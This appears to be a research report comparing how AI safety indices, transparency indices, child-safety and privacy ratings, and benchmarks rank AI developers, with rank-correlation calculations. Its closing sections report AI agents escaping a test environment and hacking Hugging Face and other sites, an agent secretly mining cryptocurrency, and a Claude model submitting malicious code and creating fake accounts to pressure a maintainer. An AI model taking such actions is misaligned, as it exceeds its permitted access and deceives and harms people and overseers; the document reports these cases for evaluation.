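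Elsewhere the panel was tougher on Anthropic. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from B to C+, and FLI named OpenAI the leader in that domain because it tested a wider range of risks and used more varied outside testers. A reviewer noted that Anthropic had no independent audit of its evaluations. The reviewers explicitly counted military work against Anthropic alone, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on it. They cited "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's Current Harms grade still rose from C+ to B-, helped by good benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance.

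These examples rule out the charge that the raters ignore bad news about Anthropic. They do not prove the raters impartial, because a rater can criticize a favourite company and still mark it down too little.

### Ratings by bodies with other concerns

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, rates chatbots by the risks they pose to children and teenagers. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rates Claude a moderate risk. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* gives several of the other ratings, and Common Sense Media's published list adds Meta AI.

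| Company | Product | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Moderate |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-5 | High |
| Google | Gemini's versions for children and schools | High |
| Meta | Meta AI | Unacceptable |
| xAI | Grok | Unacceptable |

This agrees with the combined order of the three safety indices on all eight untied pairs. The other two pairs are tied, so tau-b is 8 / √(8 × 10), or 0.89. Only one of the 30 ways to assign one "moderate", two "high" and two "unacceptable" ratings to five companies matches the combined order, so a random assignment would match it about 3% of the time.

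The two lowest ratings reflect concerns about young users and have little to do with safety frameworks or rogue AI. Common Sense Media (2026) faulted Grok for failing to identify users under 18, for weak safeguards, and for often producing sexual and violent material. Common Sense Media (2025) found that Meta AI, which is open to users as young as 13, readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders and misled teenagers by claiming to be real.

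The comparison is imperfect because the products are not equivalent. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults and relatively few teenagers report using it, while the Gemini versions in the table are meant for children. Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reported an earlier rating of "minimal risk" for Claude and praise for the clarity of Anthropic's stated principles, so what a company publishes can also influence these ratings.

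Common Sense Media also has ties to the companies. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund its Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media describes as independent while acknowledging that some funders make products it tests. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure on children's safety. It still listed ChatGPT as high risk afterwards, so neither tie got OpenAI a good rating.

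Common Sense Media (2025) worked with researchers at Stanford Medicine to test how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health conditions, and judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe for that use. Anthropic's lead in the general rating did not extend to this narrower test.

Ranking AI developers on privacy gives a very different order. Incogni, which sells data-removal services, compares AI platforms on how they use people's data, how clearly they explain this, and what they collect and share. Its *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026) covers 13 platforms, including products from all nine companies in the latest FLI Index. *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2025* (2025) is closer in date to the July 2025 comparison of the safety indices.

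SecurityBrief reported that Mistral's Le Chat came first in the 2025 ranking, followed closely by ChatGPT and Grok. Meta, Microsoft and Google did worst, which leaves Claude in the middle. The five companies that all three safety indices rate form ten pairs. Five of these agree with the combined order and four are reversed, because OpenAI and xAI both rank above Anthropic, and xAI also ranks above Google and Meta. SecurityBrief doesn't give an order for the tenth pair, Google and Meta, so tau is either 0 or 0.2, close to what unrelated rankings would give.

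Mistral has the most striking result, ranking first for privacy in 2025 and last in the FLI Index a year later. Incogni credited Le Chat with limiting both the data it collects and the use of personal data for training. FLI also considers user privacy, but privacy would make up less than 2% of a company's overall score if reviewers weighted the Current Harms indicators evenly.

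## Separating disclosure and company size from safety practice

Most of what raters know about a company's safety work comes from what the company publishes. But a company can run careful tests without publishing them, or write at length about tests that aren't very good. If raters mainly reward disclosure, all three indices could rank the same companies highest without showing which ones are more careful.

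### The case that the indices rank disclosure

Raters give credit for what they can read, so a company that does safety work but doesn't publish it usually scores about the same as one that does none. Companies that publish more should therefore rank higher, whatever they do in private.

In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grades for Governance and Accountability, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F. They had published so little that some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", according to the institute. Other reviewers pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies either. Alibaba Cloud got a higher grade, a D-, even though the evidence included retaliation against a whistleblower in a sexual assault case.

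Companies also report some safety work to regulators but not to the public. Chinese rules require AI companies to file information about their algorithms and carry out security assessments before release. FLI's reviewers had a summary of these rules, but they could not easily tell a company that had done a thorough assessment for the regulator from one that had done the minimum. The rules may matter less for the most severe dangers, because no binding national standard in China explicitly covers those dangers.

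The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. Disclosure also affects which topics FLI grades. The first edition of its index left out precautions for which FLI had no conclusive evidence of differences between companies. By Summer 2025, FLI says, the availability of public evidence was one of its five criteria for choosing indicators. A practice that every company keeps secret is therefore unlikely to count toward the grades.

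Google DeepMind objected in 2025 that the ratings didn't account for all of its safety work, which is a version of the disclosure argument. A year later, Mistral objected instead to how FLI judges companies that release their model weights. That objection would still apply even if FLI knew everything about those companies.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI argue that outsiders need some commitments in writing, such as a company's risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. If a company never states its tolerance, outsiders have to infer it from the safeguards the company chooses. Once the tolerance is published, they can see whether the company later relaxes it. This is a good reason to grade published commitments, but it applies less to security or testing, which can protect people even if no one outside the company reads about them.

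Publishing nothing is also some evidence of weak safety practice. A company with strong test results has good reason to publish them, since raters will otherwise give it no credit. Companies that publish nothing are therefore more likely to have poor results, or none. This inference is weaker when publishing could cause harm or reveal trade secrets.

Disclosing a practice can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing ended only after a period of broad internal use. FLI then advised OpenAI to assess risks before such use begins. It gave no such advice to companies that had disclosed nothing on the subject.

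### Google's security and xAI's missing model card

Google may protect its models better than its scores suggest, as Stein-Perlman and one AI Lab Watch reader suspected. No public evidence can settle whether it does, and publishing a detailed account of its defences could help attackers.

The FLI Index doesn't grade the protection of model weights. Hidden strength in security could plausibly change which company ranks second, but it is unlikely to change which ranks first. Suppose FLI added security as a seventh domain with the same weight as the others. On the Summer 2026 scores, Google DeepMind trails OpenAI by 0.27 points, so it would have to beat OpenAI by a little over 1.6 points on security to overtake it, for example with an A- to OpenAI's C. To overtake Anthropic, it would need a lead of 3.9 points, or roughly an A to Anthropic's F.

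xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card is a different kind of gap. Google never promised to describe its defences in full, but xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results. Breaking that commitment is a failure of practice as well as disclosure, even if xAI had tested the model carefully.

The missing card did not affect xAI's Summer 2025 grade, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) finished scoring before the release. xAI already had zero for Risk Assessment. By the winter it had shared more about its testing, and FLI raised that grade to a D but recommended more testing before release than Grok 4 had received. The higher grade could mean that xAI was testing more or only that it was reporting more. In Summer 2026 the grade fell to a D- despite further disclosure, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in the company's assessment, including no data on whether its models could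 automate AI research.

### Removing the domain that rewards disclosure most directly

Of FLI's domains, Information Sharing rewards disclosure most directly. Without it, the Summer 2026 averages would be about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.2 for OpenAI, 1.9 for Google DeepMind and 1.3 for Meta. All nine companies would stay in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be too close to rank given FLI's rounding.

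Removing the Information Sharing domain from FLI's Summer 2025 index changes the order of one pair among the five companies that all three indices rate. xAI's overall lead over Meta was about what a one-point lead in a single domain would produce, and xAI led by about 1.3 points in Information Sharing. Without that domain, Meta would almost certainly have been narrowly ahead. FLI's order would then have matched the combined order of the three indices, and the agreement among them (Kendall's W) would have risen from 0.82 to 0.89. Rewarding disclosure directly therefore made FLI's ranking less similar to the other two.

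The other five domains still depend on published documents, so this test removes only part of the effect of disclosure. Another approach is to compare the FLI Index with a ranking that measures disclosure alone.

### Comparing the FLI Index with a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models on which others can build products. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators:

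- 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy.
- 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the measures taken to reduce them.
- 36 cover how people use the model and how the company deals with misuse.

For example, a company can earn the point for water use by stating how much water it used to train the model, even if the amount was very large. By a rough count, 20 of the 100 indicators cover subjects that FLI also grades, such as risk evaluations, system prompts and whistleblower protection. FLI used the 2024 transparency scores as one indicator in its first edition but not in later ones, so comparing its latest ranking with the 2025 scores is not circular.

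Eight companies appear in both the transparency index and FLI's Summer 2026 edition. The table re-ranks these eight, leaving out Z.ai, which the transparency index does not cover.

| Company | Transparency score | Transparency rank | FLI rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
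| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement between two orders using the squared differences in rank. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1. With *n* companies and squared differences that add up to *D*, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

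Here *D* is 18 and *n* is 8, so the correlation is 1 − 108 / 504, or about 0.79. Two random orders of eight companies would agree at least this well 1% to 2% of the time. Kendall's tau for the same ranks is 0.64, because 23 of the 28 pairs agree and 5 are reversed.

FLI's Winter 2025 edition came out in the same month as the transparency index, and the rank correlation between them is 0.71 across the seven companies they share. This figure is lower mainly because xAI ranked fourth of the seven in the FLI Index and last for transparency.

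The result is similar for the five companies that all three safety indices rate. The transparency scores rank them in the same order as AI Lab Watch did in July 2025, and tau is 0.6 with both the FLI Index and SaferAI's ratings from that month. The transparency ranking therefore agrees with each safety index at least as well as the safety indices agree with each other.

This correlation could arise because disclosure determines the safety rankings or because careful companies tend to be open about their work. Three details suggest that FLI's reviewers mainly reward something other than general openness.

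The two lists agree mostly on which companies belong in the top group. Both rank Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other five companies, which accounts for 15 of the 23 pairs that agree. Among the other five, six pairs agree and four are reversed, so tau is only 0.2.

DeepSeek is the clearest exception. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives it 32 points and xAI 14, yet xAI ranks above DeepSeek in the FLI Index. DeepSeek releases its model weights, but it has published no safety framework and little evidence of testing for severe risks. In FLI's grading, openness about how a model works doesn't make up for those gaps.

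The 2024 results provide a stronger counterexample. Wan and colleagues report how far each company's score fell between 2024 and 2025, and adding those points back gives 2024 scores of 60 for Meta, 51 for Anthropic, 49 for OpenAI and 47 for Google. Meta was the most transparent of the four that May, but in December it had the lowest FLI score of all six companies rated. Only two of the six pairs of these four companies have the same order on both lists, which gives a tau of −0.33. FLI's reviewers even criticized one form of openness, Meta's release of its model weights, because it lets malicious users remove the safeguards.

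Four companies are too few for a reliable correlation, but Meta's case shows that a company can disclose a lot and still rank low. Disclosure about safety could still strongly affect a company's rank. Someone could test this by recalculating the transparency scores using only the 20 or so indicators that overlap with FLI's.

Anthropic's lead in transparency also didn't depend on cooperating with the researchers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers prepared the reports for Anthropic and five others. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher on average, but Anthropic still disclosed more than OpenAI. The only two items OpenAI disclosed and Anthropic didn't were a bug bounty, which pays people for finding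 flaws, and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

### Answering FLI's survey

FLI's survey gives companies another way to disclose information, and participation has changed over time. If answering the survey strongly affected grades, a company's grade should rise when it starts answering and fall when it stops. The table shows each company's overall score and whether it answered.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
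|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13, no | 2.64, no | 2.67, yes | 2.66, yes |
| OpenAI | 1.32, no | 2.10, yes | 2.31, yes | 2.28, yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55, no | 1.76, no | 2.08, yes | 2.01, yes |
| Meta | 0.65, no | 1.06, no | 1.10, no | 1.32, yes |
| xAI | 0.75, yes | 1.23, yes | 1.17, yes | 0.65, no |
| Z.ai | 1.11, yes | 0.62, yes | 1.12, yes | 0.88, yes |

In the first edition, "no" includes three companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) that only pointed FLI to public sources. FLI lowered the transparency grade of companies that didn't engage by one step. One step is about 0.3 points in one of six domains, or 0.05 points overall. The closest companies in the ranking were 0.10 points apart, so the penalty couldn't have changed the order. xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), the two companies that answered in full, had the best transparency grades but came fifth and fourth overall.

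In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed survey responses only from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Anthropic ranked first without responding, and got an A- in Information Sharing, where OpenAI got a B. Anthropic and Google DeepMind began responding the following winter. Their scores rose by an average of 0.18 points, while those of the five companies that had neither started nor stopped responding rose by an average of 0.27.

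Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Meta started answering the survey and rose in the ranking, while xAI stopped answering and fell, which suggests that answering may affect a company's rank. Any effect should be strongest in Information Sharing, where answering is an indicator, and in Governance and Accountability, because nearly half of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing. The next table compares the changes in those two grades.

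| Company | Survey | Governance | Information Sharing | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Started answering | D to D+ | D- to D+ | +0.15 |
| xAI | Stopped answering | D to F | C to D | −0.33 |
| DeepSeek | Did not answer either time | D to F | C- to D- | −0.33 |
| Z.ai | Answered both times | D to F | C- to D | −0.28 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not answer either time | D+ to D- | D+ to D | −0.15 |

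The effects are approximate because they are based on letter grades. But DeepSeek lost as much as xAI in these two domains even though its participation did not change, and Z.ai lost nearly as much while continuing to answer. So the fact that xAI stopped answering probably explains little of its fall.

The evidence for an effect on Meta is stronger, because its grades rose while those of four similar companies fell. The survey may have given reviewers new details of Meta's whistleblowing policy. But the reviewers also noticed a change in the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. Meta finished 0.44 points ahead of fifth-place Z.ai, so it would still have finished fourth without the 0.15 points.

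FLI gives other reasons for both moves. Besides publishing its fuller framework, Meta had run more internal and external evaluations. FLI found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and reviewers criticized the company over reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of minors. These reports did not depend on xAI disclosing anything.

### Compulsory publication

Laws that require companies to publish their safety policies offer another test. If the lower-ranked companies had good practices that they hadn't written about, they should have begun to catch up with the leaders once they had to publish.

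California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. As the American and European deadlines approached in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks.

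The gap between the leaders and the rest nevertheless grew, as the average FLI scores for the same eight companies show.

| Companies | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Gap | 1.28 | 1.48 |

This is weak evidence against the idea that companies have good safety practices they don't disclose. Three of the five lower-ranked companies are Chinese, and none of them had published a framework by Summer 2026. Most of the group's decline came from DeepSeek and xAI, which each lost more than half a point. FLI's indicators and panel had also changed slightly.

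A fairer comparison uses only the Safety Frameworks grades of the five companies that have published frameworks. In Winter 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C+, while Meta and xAI each had a D+, a gap of 1.0 points. In Summer 2026, the top three averaged 2.33 and the other two 1.35, a gap of 0.98. Publishing more barely narrowed the gap between the two groups, although Meta moved closer to the leaders while xAI declined.

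Even this comparison doesn't show what the companies do in private. Meta and xAI already had frameworks before the deadlines, so the laws mostly affected how much they wrote. The California fines also give companies a reason to avoid firm promises they might break, which could lower their grades even if their practices stayed the same or improved. And a company can meet the EU requirement by sending its framework to the AI Office without publishing it, so Mistral, which got an F for having no published framework, may still have given one to regulators.

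Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code were slightly more transparent than those that had not. But transparent companies may be more willing to sign, so this does not show that signing increased transparency. FLI also counts signing the code as an indicator under Information Sharing, so a company that signs gains some credit there before publishing anything new.

Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, FLI's president, blamed the poor Winter 2025 grades on a lack of regulation. The first months of new rules are too short a period to judge whether he was right. The risk-assessment summaries that SB 53 requires with new frontier models would provide better evidence. If a company that used to disclose little published strong assessments and its grades then rose sharply, that would show that its earlier grades had understated its safety practice.

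### Company size

Large companies have more lawyers, policy staff and engineers to write documents and answer questionnaires. Size could therefore raise scores without making models any safer.

SaferAI's ratings give little support to company size as an explanation. In its December 2025 paper, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, while the much smaller Anthropic scored 34%. The five American technology giants it rated (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA) averaged 18.6%, and the other seven companies averaged 19.4%. The giants all scored between 16% and 21%, while the others ranged from 8% to 34%. Microsoft also scored only 3% on AI Lab Watch in July 2025, far behind OpenAI.

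G42 had the third-highest score, 24%, with far fewer resources than Microsoft. It is an imperfect example because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Still, G42 published a better-rated document than Microsoft once it knew what to include, so size is unlikely to explain Microsoft's lower score.

Transparency doesn't follow size closely either. The three companies that Wan and colleagues scored as most transparent were IBM, which is very large, and AI21 Labs and Writer, which are much smaller. All three mainly sell to other businesses. Amazon scored 39 for transparency, four points more than OpenAI, but SaferAI rated Amazon's framework 15 points lower than OpenAI's. A company that discloses a lot in general doesn't necessarily write a strong safety framework.

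FLI considered the opposite bias in its first edition, that its standards might be unfair to small or less advanced companies. It thought about giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, but decided against it for simplicity and said the choice did not affect the ranking. That is true only for some versions of the bonus, because adding a third of a point to Zhipu AI's overall score would have raised it from 1.11 to 1.44, ahead of OpenAI's 1.32. FLI must have had a smaller adjustment in mind, or not considered Zhipu AI eligible.

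### Model capability

Capability is a more plausible common cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the FLI Index and also make many of the most capable models. A company with a more capable model has more dangers to test for, faces more questions from governments and customers, and may have more money for safety research.

The order could still reflect real differences in safety practice, since more capable models may lead a company to test more carefully. Capability would make the order misleading only if raters gave credit for it directly, or if it led companies to publish more about safety without doing more safety work.

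FLI selects companies partly by using a public leaderboard, so changes in its selection provide a rough test of whether safety scores move with capability. In Winter 2025 FLI kept Meta in the index even though it had no model at the highest level of capability. In Summer 2026 DeepSeek needed a similar exception and Meta apparently did not, which suggests that Meta had caught up while DeepSeek had fallen behind. Their safety scores moved in the same directions, with Meta gaining 0.22 points and DeepSeek losing 0.55.

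xAI doesn't fit the pattern. It needed no exception in either edition, yet its score fell by 0.52 points. DeepSeek's earlier results don't fit either. Its models were good enough to earn it a place in the Summer 2025 index, where it came last. Both companies show that strong models don't guarantee a good safety score.

The test is limited because FLI excludes companies whose models are far from the frontier, which leaves a narrow range of capability to compare. SaferAI's wider selection helps a little. Cohere and Magic, which are not leading model developers, scored 8% and 11%, while xAI, whose models are much more capable, scored 16%. But G42, which is also not a leading model developer, scored 24%, so capability and score are only loosely related even in SaferAI's ratings.

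## Checking the order against tests, incidents and inside access

Companies write most of the evidence behind the three indices. Outsiders also test the models, record what goes wrong when people use them, and occasionally inspect a company's work from the inside. If the usual order reflects real differences in safety practice, the outsiders' findings should at least partly match it.

### The Current Harms domain

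The FLI Index already includes some outside evidence. Its Current Harms domain grades how models behave and what harm they have done, rather than what companies promise. The table shows the grades of the five companies that all three indices rate.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | B | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
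| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D+ | F | F |

Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI in this domain in Winter 2025. Its own grade fell slightly, but OpenAI's fell further, by about 1.3 points. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had changed the domain's tests since the summer. That winter it also recommended that OpenAI do more to prevent psychosis and suicide linked to chatbots, and act less adversarially towards alleged victims. The published grades don't show how much the new tests and the concerns behind these recommendations each contributed to the change.

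In the same edition, the Current Harms grades reversed much of the order in the lower half of the index. xAI got an F, Z.ai a D, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud a D+. Of the ten pairs these five companies form, three tie and the other seven are in the opposite order to the overall ranking.

The domain order matched the overall order much more closely in Summer 2026. Of the 36 pairs among nine companies, 29 agree with the overall order, four tie and three are reversed. In the reversed pairs, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both with a C-, rank above Meta, and DeepSeek, with a D-, ranks above xAI. Some agreement is expected because the domain counts towards the overall score. The domain also combines test results with other evidence, so the tests need to be examined separately.

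### What the benchmarks measure

Four of the nine indicators are benchmarks, standard sets of tests that researchers outside the companies designed:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, judge the answers in four of the five.
- AIR-Bench, also in Stanford's collection, makes 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies, in 314 categories, and counts how often the model refuses.
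- TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to score truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
- The dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, averages six tests of traits such as honesty under pressure and resistance to misuse.

The results below come from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) Summer 2026 evidence. Higher scores are better except on the CAIS dashboard. The bottom row compares each benchmark with FLI's overall order of the same eight companies, using the version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

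| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
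| Tau with FLI's order | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

All four benchmarks agree with the FLI Index more than unrelated rankings usually would. Much of that agreement comes from Mistral, which ranks last on all four. Without Mistral, the four values of tau fall to between 0.25 and 0.52.

Adding up each company's ranks on the four benchmarks gives the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, xAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Mistral. Anthropic and OpenAI stay at the top, nearly tied with rank sums of 8.5 and 9.5. Google DeepMind drops from third to sixth and isn't in the top three on any benchmark. On these tests alone, the usual top group of three companies shrinks to two.

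Two of Google DeepMind's figures look odd. Its model scored 0.00 on the HELM test of social bias, far worse than guessing. The test requires answers to match the correct one exactly, so the model may have answered in the wrong format. The published average of 0.87 matches the average of the other four tests. Including the zero would lower it to 0.70, ahead of only Mistral. On AIR-Bench, the company's average of 0.77 is below all four of its category scores, which range from 0.81 to 0.85, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. Averaging the four gives about 0.83, which would put Google DeepMind above DeepSeek and xAI on that benchmark, but still sixth overall.

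No test results were available for Meta's current model, Muse Spark. Meta's D- for Current Harms therefore rests entirely on other evidence, and its position below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is no evidence of whose model is safer in tests.

High scores can also mislead, since a model that refused everything would get full marks on AIR-Bench. Z.ai's model leads on AIR-Bench but scored 0.46, the lowest of the eight, on XSTest, a HELM test of the balance between refusing harmful requests and being helpful. Refusing too much can lower an XSTest score, but the same model refused almost none of the hazardous virology questions on the CAIS dashboard, so its safeguards seem uneven rather than strict.

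Three of the benchmarks date from 2024, so developers have had well over a year to prepare for them. One FLI reviewer described passing such tests as "basic functionality". Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba Cloud all score between 0.96 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, so that benchmark can no longer separate the best models.

### The CAIS dashboard, test by test

The CAIS tests are harder and measure traits that don't automatically improve as models become more capable. The dashboard therefore helps answer the earlier question of whether safety rankings simply follow capability. Lower is better for every number in the table.

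| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI agents | 44.5 | 41.5 | 68.0 | 75.8 | – | 90.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 43.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Misjudged confidence | 28.1 | 41.9 | 50.3 | 58.5 | 66.3 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 80.5 |
| Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 53.8 | 15.8 | 38.5 | 48.3 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
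| Deception in text games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 56.6 | 60.1 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 66.1 |
| Needless harm in text games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 17.2 | 3.9 | 26.2 | 19.5 |

The first test comes closest to the usual ranking. It measures how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) resist malicious users and hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. OpenAI is slightly ahead of Anthropic. Next come Google DeepMind, Z.ai, xAI, and then DeepSeek and Mistral almost level, in the same order as in FLI's ranking. Resisting attack probably takes deliberate safety work, so a good score here is better evidence of safety practice than a high refusal rate on well-known requests. But the other five tests give quite different orders. For example, xAI does best at avoiding needless harm in games, and Z.ai beats Anthropic on honesty under pressure.

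The virology scores fit the dashboard's average only if they show the share of hazardous questions that a model did not refuse. On that reading, xAI's Grok answered 44% of them, about the same as Claude, while OpenAI's model answered 84% and Google DeepMind's nearly all. Yet in the ratings based on company documents, SaferAI scored xAI far below OpenAI on risk treatment, and AI Lab Watch gave xAI nothing for preventing misuse. Those ratings concern earlier documents and models, and companies may run filters outside the model that a test like this doesn't trigger. Even so, a company with a weak framework can evidently have a fairly strong safeguard in a particular area.

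The size of Anthropic's lead also depends on this one test. Without it, Anthropic would average 33.3 on the dashboard and OpenAI 33.9. Leaving out the test of attacks on agents instead would move xAI from third to second, ahead of OpenAI. It would also move Alibaba Cloud from fifth to seventh, because Alibaba Cloud has no result on that test and its current average therefore excludes one of the harder tests.

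### The indicators that are not tests

The other five Current Harms indicators cover fine-tuning, watermarking, privacy, military use, and major incidents. FLI checks whether fine-tuning, the further training that customers do for their own purposes, can remove a model's safeguards. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the full weights of their frontier models without protection against this. The other six companies keep the weights of their best models private.

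Google DeepMind does well on watermarking because it marks both text and images with watermarks that a detector can recognise. FLI found no watermarking by Anthropic, xAI or Mistral. The Chinese companies label AI-generated content because the law requires it, so credit on this indicator may reflect regulation more than a company's own choices.

The companies differ little on privacy. All nine train on at least some users' conversations by default. Anthropic began doing so in August 2025, having previously used conversations only with a user's explicit consent or when its systems flagged a breach of its usage policy. On military use, reviewers weighed Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, against its later refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

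These indicators help explain why the grades differ from the benchmark rankings. xAI ranks above Google DeepMind on the combined benchmarks, but it got an F and Google DeepMind got a C. Reviewers attributed xAI's grade to Grok's sexualised images. For Meta, they cited a New Mexico jury's finding that the company had misled consumers and endangered children, with penalties of $375 million.

Evidence about harm can come from outside the company responsible, but someone has to make it public. The table gives one incident from FLI's evidence for each company.

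| Company | Incident | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hackers used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations | Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide | The family sued |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini allegedly contributed to a user's suicide | The family sued |
| Meta | Chatbots allegedly held romantic or sexual conversations with minors | A US state sued, and a court unsealed documents |
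| xAI | Grok generated sexualised images, including of children | Journalists and researchers counted the images |
| DeepSeek | More than a million records lay open in an unprotected database | A security firm found them |
| Z.ai | A chatbot collected more user data than people had agreed to | A Chinese government centre named the company |
| Alibaba Cloud | An agent in training secretly used computing power to mine cryptocurrency | Alibaba's researchers described it in a paper |
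| Mistral | Hackers stole about 450 code repositories | Hackers threatened to leak them |

These are very different kinds of failure, and Mistral was the victim in its case. A company with hundreds of millions of users is also more likely to face lawsuits than one with few, even if its product is safer per conversation. The public knows about the Anthropic and Alibaba incidents largely because the companies reported them. Reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" its incident, so admitting a problem does not always hurt a company much. A disclosure that lowers a company's score in one domain may also raise its score in Information Sharing, which has an indicator for reporting serious incidents.

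### Misbehaving agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, just before reports of misbehaving agents began to multiply. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of US Representative Lieu, reports that the agents used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services.

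By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). No other company in the indices is known to have published such a long list of its own cases. That doesn't mean OpenAI's agents misbehave most, because a company that never reviews its tests can keep reporting no incidents even if some occurred. Anthropic had reported no incidents from its cybersecurity tests until it reviewed them after OpenAI's disclosure and found three.

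A company's own list may also be incomplete. In September, six research groups said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other sites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The think tank IAPS points out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the public depends on voluntary disclosure to learn about the attack. It wanted Congress to ask, among other things, whether OpenAI had noticed the breach before Hugging Face did.

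Anthropic's most serious case came from an outside test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the test doesn't show how the product behaves with its normal protections.

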